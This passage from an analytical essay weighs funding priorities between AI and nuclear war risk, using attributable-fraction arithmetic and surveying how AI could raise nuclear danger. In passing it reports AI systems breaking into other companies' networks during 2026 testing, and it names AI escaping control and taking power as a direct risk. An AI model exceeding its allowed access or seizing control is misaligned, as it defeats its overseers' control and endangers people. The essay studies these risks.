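The model is about lost consumption, so its results don't carry over directly to extinction. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into consumption by treating the death of a given share of the population as at least five times as bad as losing the same share of consumption. This conversion makes little sense if everyone dies. The welfare formula also fails, because −1/C falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so society would accept almost any sacrifice to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction. Martin and Pindyck mention nuclear war as a less likely but certainly catastrophic event, and leave it out of their calculations.

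The paper stresses that its inputs are rough. Its figure for nuclear terrorism averages one estimate that implies an attack about every 14 years with others that imply one about every 200 years. Some of the choices are also very close. At a risk aversion of 4, adding storms to the best set would lower the set's score by only about a tenth of a percent, so a slight change in the assumed cost would reverse the advice to leave storms out.

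The model is of limited use to today's donors because the projects they fund are small relative to the world economy. Funders expect to give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026, which is less than 0.002 percent of a world economy of over $100 trillion. Spending on this scale doesn't leave the world too poor to work on nuclear risk as well, so the rule for marginal value is a better guide. The model would become relevant if governments considered something far more expensive, such as halting AI development for many years and giving up much of its economic benefit.

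### High background risk

Finally, independent risks affect each other's priority through the value of the future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity faces a high risk of extinction should put less value on reducing any one risk, because something else will probably end humanity soon anyway. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* explains this conclusion with a simple model that Thorstad, Ord and Tom Adamczewski developed. In the model, every century has the same value and the same extinction risk r, and nothing has value after extinction.

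In this model, where r is the total risk per century, surviving the present century is worth an average of 1/r centuries, counting the present one. That is six centuries if r is 1 in 6 and 500 if r is 0.2 percent. Suppose nuclear war contributes an independent 0.1 percent to the total. Removing that risk for one century gains 0.1 percent of 1/r centuries, multiplied by the chance of escaping every other risk. The gain is about half a year of civilisation if r is 1 in 6, and about 50 years if r is 0.2 percent.

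This doesn't make AI a better or worse choice than nuclear war, since the same 1/r multiplies the gain from reducing either. But if AI or anything else will keep the risk high in every later century, the future that extinction would destroy is probably short, and a war that kills a tenth of humanity matters more relative to extinction. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe on that scale. Someone who expects permanently high risk from AI therefore has less reason to dismiss nuclear war on the grounds that it would leave survivors.

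The main reply is that the risk may be high now and much lower later, an idea known as the time of perils. In Muñoz Morán's example, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2229 percent for a hundred years, or about 20 percent in total, and 0.01 percent a year after that. The universe lasts 10,000 years, and an intervention halves the risk for the first five years. The intervention is then worth about 29 years of civilisation, compared with only about 2.5 if the yearly risk stayed at 0.2229 percent. Someone can therefore believe both that the risk is high now and that the future is very valuable, but only if they have a reason to expect the risk to fall.

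*Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a different defence from Ord, who told an interviewer that reducing existential risk is worthwhile whether the total risk is high or low. When it is low, the future is worth more, and when it is high, the work is likely to be neglected, so the next dollar should achieve more. The first claim follows from the model. So does a version of the second, because cutting this century's total risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century at any level of r. But a high risk isn't necessarily neglected, and work on one small risk can't remove a tenth of a total that comes mostly from others.

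Muñoz Morán also varies how long an intervention lasts, which can change which of two risks takes priority. A law that limits computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. In the example with falling risk, halving the danger for 50 years instead of five makes the intervention about ten times as valuable. Protection that lasts ten times as long can therefore make up for the risk being about a tenth as likely.

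## When one risk raises another

If the risks from AI and nuclear war are independent, working on one does not change the chance of the other. The premise of separability is that every pair of risks is independent in this way. Whether it is safe to assume this depends on how the risks are connected.

A direct risk is the chance that a hazard causes a catastrophe by itself, as when an AI system escapes control and takes power. A risk factor raises the chance of catastrophe from other hazards. The usual example is war between great powers. Even a war that killed far too few people to end humanity could push governments to use nuclear weapons or invent worse ones. Something that lowers the chance, such as a hotline between rival capitals, is what the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls a security factor.

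Two risks have a common cause when a third factor raises both. Rivalry between the United States and China could lead each country to keep more missiles on alert and to test its AI systems less carefully. The nuclear and AI risks would then rise and fall together even if AI had no effect on nuclear war. In a cascade, one disaster sets off the next. For example, an attack on power grids causes a financial crash, the crash causes riots, and a government that fears the riots starts a war. In a compound catastrophe, two disasters together do what neither could do alone. A nuclear war might leave a few million survivors, who might then die in a pandemic that a larger population would have survived.

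The most useful work depends on how the risks are connected. Stopping either disaster prevents a compound catastrophe, and breaking any link stops a cascade. When two risks share only a common cause, removing one doesn't reduce the other, so working on the cause may be more efficient.

*The Precipice* measures the risk factors that Ord's table leaves out by how much lower the total risk would be without each one. Ord borrowed the idea from public health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, although smoking is not itself a disease. He estimates that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. Since he puts the total at 1 in 6, great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. That is 17 times the 0.1 points in his table for nuclear war, and Ord is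 confident that it exceeds all natural risks combined. Some of the 1.7 points must also be nuclear risk, because a nuclear war could easily begin as a war between great powers, so such figures can be compared but not added together.

### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how AI that already existed or was close to release could raise the risk from other sources. Governments that see AI as an arms race may cut corners on safety, neglect other dangers, and become more likely to fight a war with nuclear or biological weapons. They also point to social media, where recommendation algorithms spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions. A public that distrusts its government is harder to protect in a pandemic, and a divided legislature finds it harder to pass laws about any large danger. AI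 could also help someone design a pathogen, or help a repressive regime stay in power permanently by closely watching its citizens.

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram of these routes, AI's effect on rivalry between states leads to five of six sources of existential risk, while its effect on surveillance leads to only one, the permanent repressive regime. They tentatively infer that rivalry matters more, but call such inferences "speculative at best". They are right to be cautious, because counting arrows is a poor way to judge how large the effects are. One arrow connects AI to climate change through the energy used in training. The paper cites an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training one language model, less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions. Training has grown enormously since then, but the arrow would look the same. The paper also sets aside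 most of the ways AI might reduce other risks, so the diagram doesn't show AI's net effect.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause a collapse without any single decisive event such as a takeover. On this "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until they fail under a shock they would once have absorbed. In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals control networks of hacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, years of disinformation make order harder to restore, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

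One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because those economies recovered. Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many small effects. Kasirzadeh answers that a realistic account has to be complex, that regulators could watch for warning signs, and that simulations could test the hypothesis. Until such tests exist, the story describes a possible cascade but not how probable it is.

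### A model with a joint term

A small model with invented numbers helps to show how large an interaction must be before it changes a donor's choice. Let A be the level of the AI hazard and N the level of the nuclear hazard. Both are 1 today, and each would be 0 if the hazard disappeared. The risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, is

5A + 2N + 5AN

Of the 12 points in total, AI contributes 5 by itself and nuclear weapons contribute 2. The remaining 5 are the joint term, which exists only when both hazards are present. It could include, for example, a nuclear war that begins because AI has shortened the time leaders have to check a warning.

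Removing the AI hazard would reduce the total risk from 12 points to 2, and removing the nuclear hazard instead would reduce it from 12 to 5. AI therefore accounts for 10 points, or 83 percent of the risk, and nuclear weapons account for 7 points, or 58 percent. The shares add up to 142 percent (17 ÷ 12) because removing either hazard would eliminate the 5 joint points, so those points count toward both.

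Epidemiologists know this result well. An exposure's attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) give hypothetical yearly rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. Without smoking, the rate in the last group would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of their cases. Without alcohol it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 67 percent. By coincidence the total is again 142 percent. With more causes, it could rise without limit.

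Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes that there is still debate about whether totals above 100 percent are acceptable. Such totals do no harm if people remember that the shares overlap. Rothman and Greenland describe critics who forgot this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused as much as 40 percent of cancers. The critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40 percent was left over. They assumed that each cancer has only one cause. In the same way, someone who hears that AI accounts for 83 percent of the risk in the model might conclude that nuclear weapons account for at most 17 percent, even though removing them would prevent 58 percent of the risk.

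A hazard that looks minor by itself can do much more harm in combination with another. In a 2022 paper, Pearce and Greenland consider 1,000 people who smoke and have been exposed to asbestos, 35 of whom get lung cancer. Asbestos alone causes 4 of the cases, smoking alone causes 9, 21 need both, and 1 has other causes. Judged by its direct effect, asbestos is less than half as dangerous as smoking. But removing asbestos would prevent 25 cases, nearly as many as the 30 that removing smoking would prevent.

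A cause can also have a high share because someone defines it broadly. Rothman and Greenland recall a well-publicised claim from 1960 that the environment causes as much as 90 percent of cancer. They point out that if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, it has some part in every case, so the right figure is 100 percent. As AI spreads through power grids, laboratories and military planning, it too will have some part in almost any catastrophe. Its attributable fraction could then approach 100 percent, which wouldn't help a donor work out which AI systems to worry about.

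#### What the totals can hide

The shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up wrongly even when the causes don't interact. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures, where no one has both. One affects 20 percent of the population and doubles the risk of cancer, and the other affects 30 percent and triples it. The usual formula, applied to each exposure separately, attributes 17 percent of cases to the first and 37.5 percent to the second, or about 54 percent in total. Yet removing both exposures would prevent only 44 percent of cases. The error arises because each calculation treats everyone without that exposure as if they had only the background risk. Forecasts of catastrophe can contain a similar error when separate teams make different assumptions about what the rest of the world will be like.

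Shares can also add up perfectly when causes interact. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill if exposed to either of two causes and one who falls ill only if exposed to both. Each cause alone makes one person ill, and together they make two people ill. The total is the same as if the effects were separate, because the overlap in the first person cancels out the joint effect in the second.

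Independent catastrophes that would each kill everyone overlap in the same way as the causes in that first person. If their risks are 5 and 2 percent, the overlap is only 0.1 percentage points, so the model leaves it out.

### Why a split of blame does not set priorities

Several methods force the shares to add up to 100 percent. The best known is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages a hazard's contribution over every order in which one could remove the hazards. If AI goes first, removing it saves 10 points, and removing nuclear weapons afterwards saves 2. If nuclear weapons go first, removing them saves 7 points, and removing AI afterwards saves 5. The averages are

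AI: (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5

Nuclear: (2 + 7) ÷ 2 = 4.5

Each hazard ends up with its direct risk and half of the joint term.

Two other methods divide the total differently. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) relies on a single order of effects. In the model, AI would be five times as important as nuclear weapons (10 points against 2) if it were removed first, and somewhat less important (5 against 7) if nuclear weapons were removed first. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes "causal pie weights", which give each combination of causes its own share. AI alone would get five twelfths of the risk, nuclear weapons alone two twelfths, and the two together five twelfths. This method is the most informative of the three because it shows the joint share separately.

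Rothman and Greenland think there is no reasonable way to divide a joint effect between its causes. In their example, one strain of fowl develops yellow shanks, but only if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain develops it. A farmer who owns only that strain, and gives some of the birds white corn, will think the cause is diet. Both farmers describe the birds correctly, and counting more birds wouldn't settle whether the cause is genes or diet.

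Even if everyone agreed on a split, a donor would still need to know how much the total risk falls when one hazard falls a little. For that purpose, the joint term counts in full for both hazards. Suppose a sum of money could reduce the AI hazard by 1 percent or the nuclear hazard by 1.5 percent. Shapley values rank AI higher, by 7.5 to 6.75 (1.5 × 4.5), but spending the money on AI would remove 0.1 points of risk, while spending it on the nuclear hazard would remove 0.105. The Shapley ranking is wrong here because it counts only half of the joint risk that nuclear work would prevent.

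### When the ranking changes

If the two hazards cost the same to reduce, AI stays ahead in the model, by 10 points to 7. The joint term adds 5 points to each hazard, which lowers the ratio of AI's score to the other's from 2.5 to 1.4 but cannot reverse the ranking. A defender of the likelihood argument can therefore drop the premise that the risks are separable and keep the ranking, as long as costs are equal.

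Now suppose the nuclear hazard costs half as much to reduce, so a given sum removes twice as large a fraction of it. AI still comes first on direct risk alone, by 5 to 4, but nuclear work comes first, by 14 to 10, when the joint term is included. A donor who assessed the risks separately would choose AI and prevent less harm than by funding nuclear work.

At half the cost, the joint term doesn't have to be anywhere near 5 points to change the ranking. Anything above 1 point is enough. If the nuclear hazard is c times as cheap to reduce, the two options tie when the joint term equals

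(direct AI risk − c × direct nuclear risk) ÷ (c − 1)

The table gives this threshold for the model and for Ord's estimates of 10 and 0.1 percentage points, treated as direct risks.

| How many times cheaper the nuclear hazard is to reduce | Joint term needed in the model (5 and 2 points) | Joint term needed with Ord's estimates (10 and 0.1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal cost) | No size is enough | No size is enough |
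| 1.5 | 4 points | 19.7 points |
| 2 | 1 point | 9.8 points |
| 5 | Nuclear already ahead | 2.4 points |
| 10 | Nuclear already ahead | 1 point |

On Ord's estimates, nuclear work can compete with AI work only if it is much cheaper or the joint term is very large. But a joint term of 1 percentage point would cut AI's lead from a hundred times to ten, because eliminating the risk from AI would reduce total risk by 11 points and eliminating the risk from nuclear weapons would reduce it by 1.1.

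The widest gaps in likelihood are the easiest to shrink in this way. In the 2024 calculation, AI is 1.7 million times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Suppose one in a thousand of the AI extinctions in that estimate could not happen without nuclear weapons. Removing nuclear weapons would then do about a thousandth as much good as removing the AI hazard, and the ratio would fall to about 1,000. AI would still have a big lead, but someone who relies on the original ratio has to believe that fewer than one in a million AI extinctions would need nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that belief.

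The model also gives some support for working on common causes. If an agreement between the great powers lowered both hazards by 10 percent, the total risk would fall by 1.65 points, from 12 to 10.35. Lowering the AI hazard alone by the same proportion would reduce it by 1 point. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right that rivalry affects most sources of existential risk, easing it could do more good than its absence from the usual tables of risks suggests, though it may also be much harder than lowering one hazard.

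In a cascade, likelihood can be almost irrelevant to choosing which risk to work on. If every step in Kasirzadeh's story were necessary for the collapse, preventing any one of them would remove all of the risk, so protecting the power grids would work as well as ending disinformation. People tend to single out the last step. Rothman and Greenland compare this to treating a switch as the only cause of a light going on, because the wiring and the bulb were already in place. A donor should look for the step that costs least to prevent, wherever it comes in the chain.

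### The case for putting direct effects first

Someone who puts AI first can accept this arithmetic and point out that work on AI also shrinks the joint term. Removing nuclear weapons saves 7 points now, but it would save 4.5 if other people's work halved the AI hazard, and only 2 if the AI hazard disappeared. In the version where nuclear work costs half as much, it remains the better choice only while the AI hazard stays above 60 percent of its present level, assuming that each further step against AI costs as much as the last. So a donor who expects AI safety research to succeed soon should choose AI, even in an example built to favour nuclear work. A donor who expects the AI hazard to grow should lean towards nuclear work, because removing nuclear weapons would save 12 points if the AI hazard doubled.

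Amplification can strengthen the case for concentrating on one risk. Independent extinction risks are complements, but risks that amplify each other can be substitutes, because removing either one also removes the joint term. Suppose a budget could either halve the AI hazard or remove the nuclear hazard completely. Spending everything on AI leaves a risk of 7 points, an even split leaves about 6.6, and spending everything on nuclear weapons leaves 5. The best plan here is to work only on the nuclear hazard, even though it is the less likely one. Diminishing returns would make a split more attractive, but an interaction between two risks is not automatically a reason to work on both.

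Interactions can also be negative. Pearce and Greenland mention that a drug that makes the blood dangerously acidic could kill a patient, as could one that makes it dangerously alkaline, but a careful combination of the two might be harmless. A nuclear war that destroyed the factories that make advanced chips would delay any danger from more powerful AI. Tension between states might lead them to develop defences that also protect against accidents. If the joint term in the model were −1 instead of 5, removing nuclear weapons would lower the total risk by only 1 point, and if the term were below −2, removing them would raise the total risk. Anyone who lists only the ways AI makes other dangers worse will therefore overestimate the joint term.

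Another reply is that direct effects may be much larger than indirect ones. If a company builds an AI system that can and would seize control, the result will be catastrophic whether or not misinformation has weakened society. Fighting misinformation reduces this danger only to the extent that misinformation makes companies or governments more reckless, and people who want to prevent a takeover can probably do more by working on alignment or on rules for AI developers. Those who argue this way can accept that AI makes engineered pandemics much worse and still regard AI and nuclear war as largely separate problems. In the model, they would set the joint term for nuclear war near zero, and AI would keep its lead of 5 to 4.

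Preventing pandemics, wars and failures of the food supply one by one might not reduce the risk of extinction from AI by much. This could be so even if, as the opposing view holds, nearly every route from AI to extinction passes through a more concrete disaster of this kind. An AI system that was trying to kill people and found no nuclear weapons to use might turn to a pathogen instead. Such a case doesn't belong in the joint term, which covers only catastrophes that need both hazards. This objection is strong for deliberate attacks by very capable systems but weak for accidents, because a warning system that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile won't go on to cause a different disaster if that one is prevented. How much the joint term adds to the value of nuclear work therefore depends partly on how many AI-related nuclear wars would be accidents.

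Finally, critics can object that every risk interacts with every other. Climate change may increase tension between states, that tension may speed up weapons development, and a pandemic may distract governments from both. A donor who treated every link as a reason to act could justify almost any project. This is a fair criticism of diagrams without numbers, and it is the main weakness of the work on AI as a risk factor. But donors don't need precise numbers for every link. In the half-cost example, they only need to know whether the joint term is above or below 1 point.

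Anyone who can't tell how large the joint term is should use their average estimate, because the good each option does rises linearly with that term. Someone who thinks a joint term of 0 and one of 5 are equally likely should act as if it were 2.5. Nuclear work would then come first, by 9 to 7.5, even though there is a 50% chance that the two risks don't interact.

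## How AI could change the chance of nuclear war

The size of the joint term for AI and nuclear war depends on how AI would help cause such a war. Most researchers worry less about a machine that decides to launch missiles than about how people will use AI in warning systems, surveillance, hacking and weapons research. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), which sums up 18 months of meetings with officials, companies and academics, concludes that AI changes the speed and scale of existing dangers and how they interact.

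### Warnings and advice

A leader who hears that missiles are incoming may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. In the simplest scenario, an AI system wrongly reports an attack or exaggerates a threat, officers fail to catch the mistake, and the leader orders a strike. The second step is the least likely, because officers can compare the report with other evidence. AI adds to the danger mainly by making this check less reliable.

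Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, argues that wars fought with AI will leave less time for human judgment, and that people under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own. AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong, which makes this bias more dangerous.

An incident during the war with Iran in the spring of 2026 shows how a check can nearly fail. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to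 assess intelligence about the cargo, and its assessment was wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and discovered the report's origin.

Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and one side to use nuclear weapons. The incident is better evidence about how well the check works. It caught the chatbot's mistake only at the last moment, probably in part because the standard format made the mistake look like any other report.

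More accurate AI would solve only part of the problem. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that leaders can make disastrous choices even with correct information. They describe "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. In one experiment, researchers asked nearly 3,000 American adults to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner and without further American deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 percent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million.

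When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using either one rose to 40 percent. Nobody in the experiment used AI, and members of the public don't decide the way a president with advisers would. The result is still relevant to AI systems that list options for commanders, because adding a deadlier nuclear option made the other one look moderate.

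AI could also improve warnings. A system that compares signals from many satellites and radars might recognise a false alarm sooner than an officer could, and so give a leader more time. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* asks whether better data would reduce nuclear risk or only speed up escalation. The answer depends on two quantities:

Mistaken launches per year = false alarms per year × chance that people act on a false alarm

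If AI halves the number of false alarms but automation bias triples the chance that people act on each one, the risk rises by half. If AI cuts false alarms to a tenth, the risk falls by 70 percent despite the same bias.

An alarm from even an excellent warning system shouldn't by itself convince a leader that an attack is under way, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the system gives one false alarm every ten years. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real attack. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would still be about ten for every real attack. Engineers would also struggle to test such a system. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that data from peacetime may not resemble data from a crisis.

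AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* disagrees with Slovic and Lin, but less than the titles suggest, because in Slovic and Lin's account people still give the order to use nuclear weapons.

Changing nuclear policy is the most dependable way to break this chain. A country whose weapons can survive an attack doesn't need to fire before it is sure it is under attack, so Kimball wants nuclear states to abandon plans that call for prompt retaliation. This would help whatever happens with AI. The Irregular Warfare Center writes that the time for checking an alert is shorter than at any point since the Cold War, partly because of Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite capabilities. Taking AI out of warning systems wouldn't restore the time lost to these weapons.

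Work on the link between AI and nuclear weapons could be cheaper. Kimball proposes independent audits and automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Militaries could also require every intelligence report to state how its author used AI. There seems to be plenty left to do, since Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as relayed by Futurism, that the Pentagon appeared to have no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. Alignment research would help less, because even if it made AI systems more honest about their uncertainty, a frightened official could still misread an accurate report that a rival's missile launchers are moving.

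Some governments may want to reduce the human role deliberately. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, because an enemy may hope that a leader will hesitate to retaliate but can't expect an automatic system to hesitate. If they are right, a government that promises to keep humans in control gives up a strategic advantage and will be more tempted to break its promise.

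### Finding hidden weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Countries protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and mobile land-based launchers. AI could threaten that ability by combining data from many sensors to find these submarines and launchers. An attacker might then believe it could destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons in a single strike, and might try to in a crisis. The rival might also fire first because it fears such an attack.

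In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and two technology executives warn that AI might pinpoint every mobile launcher, make missile defences good enough to stop retaliation, and create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible.

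Others doubt that an attacker could ever find enough of an enemy's nuclear weapons to prevent retaliation. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, 80,000 Hours interview, 2026). Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects the arguments on both sides and notes that even an elaborate attack with AI-guided miniature drones might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

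To see how hard the task is, suppose a country has 5 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance that no submarine survives | Chance that no mobile launcher survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of about 100 launchers should expect about five to survive, each of which could destroy a city. Submarines are harder to find today, but there are far fewer of them, so a breakthrough in tracking them would matter more. Britain, which usually has only one armed submarine on patrol, would be especially exposed.

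The table is too reassuring for two reasons. First, missile defences could stop some of the warheads fired by surviving launchers. If each launcher carries one warhead and defences stop 90 percent of those that survive the first strike, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher has about a 61 percent chance that no warhead gets through, instead of 0.6 percent. Second, the chances may not be independent, since a new sensor that finds one launcher may find them all. But the sensor may equally miss them all, and the attacker can't run a full test without starting the war, so its biggest obstacle is being confident that the strike would work.

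*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that defending countries may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, although it isn't yet clear how. They might, for example, build decoys or use AI to hide their forces better.

But a country may react to the fear of a first strike even if no rival could carry one out. RAND researchers wrote in a 2018 article for the World Economic Forum that an adversary who felt vulnerable would rush to close the gap "by whatever means necessary". Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept much of this. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of her interview with them, they think AI could cause arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence survives. This argument is weakest on how the threatened country would respond. It could put its missiles on higher alert, which makes an accident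 more likely, but it could instead add decoys and submarines, which mostly doesn't increase that risk.

Making AI safe does little to reduce this risk, because a perfectly obedient system would still search for submarines as effectively as its owner wanted. Rules that stop one country from gaining a large lead in AI could help. So could nuclear agreements, for which there is a precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the superpowers accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 because each feared that defences would encourage a first strike. Kimball has a related worry, that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear sites during a conventional war and provoke retaliation. Reducing that risk calls for work on the link between AI and nuclear weapons, such as a rule that keeps nuclear sites off target lists.

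### Cyberattacks on command systems

AI could make nuclear war more likely by helping hackers find weaknesses faster in the networks that carry warnings and orders. If officials find an intruder in these networks, they may not be able to tell whether a rival is spying or preparing to attack. A country can't retaliate if its orders don't reach its forces, so officials might give more commanders the authority to launch, or launch before they lose the ability to do so.

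Biddle recounts how AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing in 2026. This is strong evidence that AI can attack ordinary networks, but much weaker evidence about nuclear command systems, which, as Delaney notes, governments can cut off completely from outside networks. An attack on these systems is therefore most likely to fail at getting in, provided that governments actually keep them separate. Warning and communication systems that also serve conventional forces are harder to isolate.

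A cyberattack could cause a nuclear war even if it didn't reach nuclear command systems. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American generals have indicated they would answer a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this successful deterrence, since no rival has tested the threat. The threat is less reassuring if AI lets criminals or small groups cause damage on that scale, because they may have no territory to retaliate against, and officials might blame the wrong country.

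AI can also find flaws for defenders to repair, and defenders have the advantage of access to their own systems. Whether AI helps or harms therefore depends partly on who uses it first. AI companies can help by limiting what their public models will do for attackers, but governments can build their own tools. Against attacks by governments, the more useful measures deal with nuclear systems or their exposure to cyberattack, such as separating nuclear networks from conventional ones and agreeing not to enter each other's command systems. Separation is the safer choice because such an agreement would be hard to verify.

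### A race for superintelligence

The last pathway is the competition to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that is falling behind may expect its rival to use superintelligence to neutralize its nuclear weapons and dominate it. It may then attack the rival's AI projects while it still can. If the rival retaliates, the conflict may escalate to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

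Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. No country would try to gain a monopoly on advanced AI, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could escalate from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to damage and hard to bury.

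The paper recommends that governments stop sabotage from growing into a war by making these steps clear in advance, putting data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI might carry out some inspections by examining a project's code on site and reporting only whether the project complies. The same idea might eventually help with nuclear treaties, where governments also want to prove compliance without revealing secrets.

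The paper supports its warning about preventive attacks with two historical cases. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, although both countries went on to build nuclear arsenals. The cases are therefore at least as much reason to expect restraint as to expect preventive attacks.

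Critics dispute most steps of the argument for MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford doubts that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose AI systems did all its AI research could turn a short lead into a very long one. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rising threats would still slow the project, make it more expensive and push it towards less dangerous methods.

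Another objection to MAIM, raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that rivals may miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal work for one and attack without cause. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. Rivals would fear a breakthrough either way, but a government that has announced a policy of sabotage may find it easier to start. Its rivals may also be quicker to blame it for an ordinary accident in a data centre.

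Delaney estimates probabilities for the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country that might attack. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI down.

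The same figures imply a chance of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. Most of that need not be nuclear war, since the attacks might be limited to hacking and the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres. But this is the case in which a nuclear war could start, and it isn't much less likely than the peaceful one. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, and they apply only if the United States might build superintelligence well ahead of others.

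The weakest link is the decision to attack the territory of a nuclear power. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts. Some have still fought each other, though. According to a November 2026 paper by Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan during a several-day conflict in May 2025.

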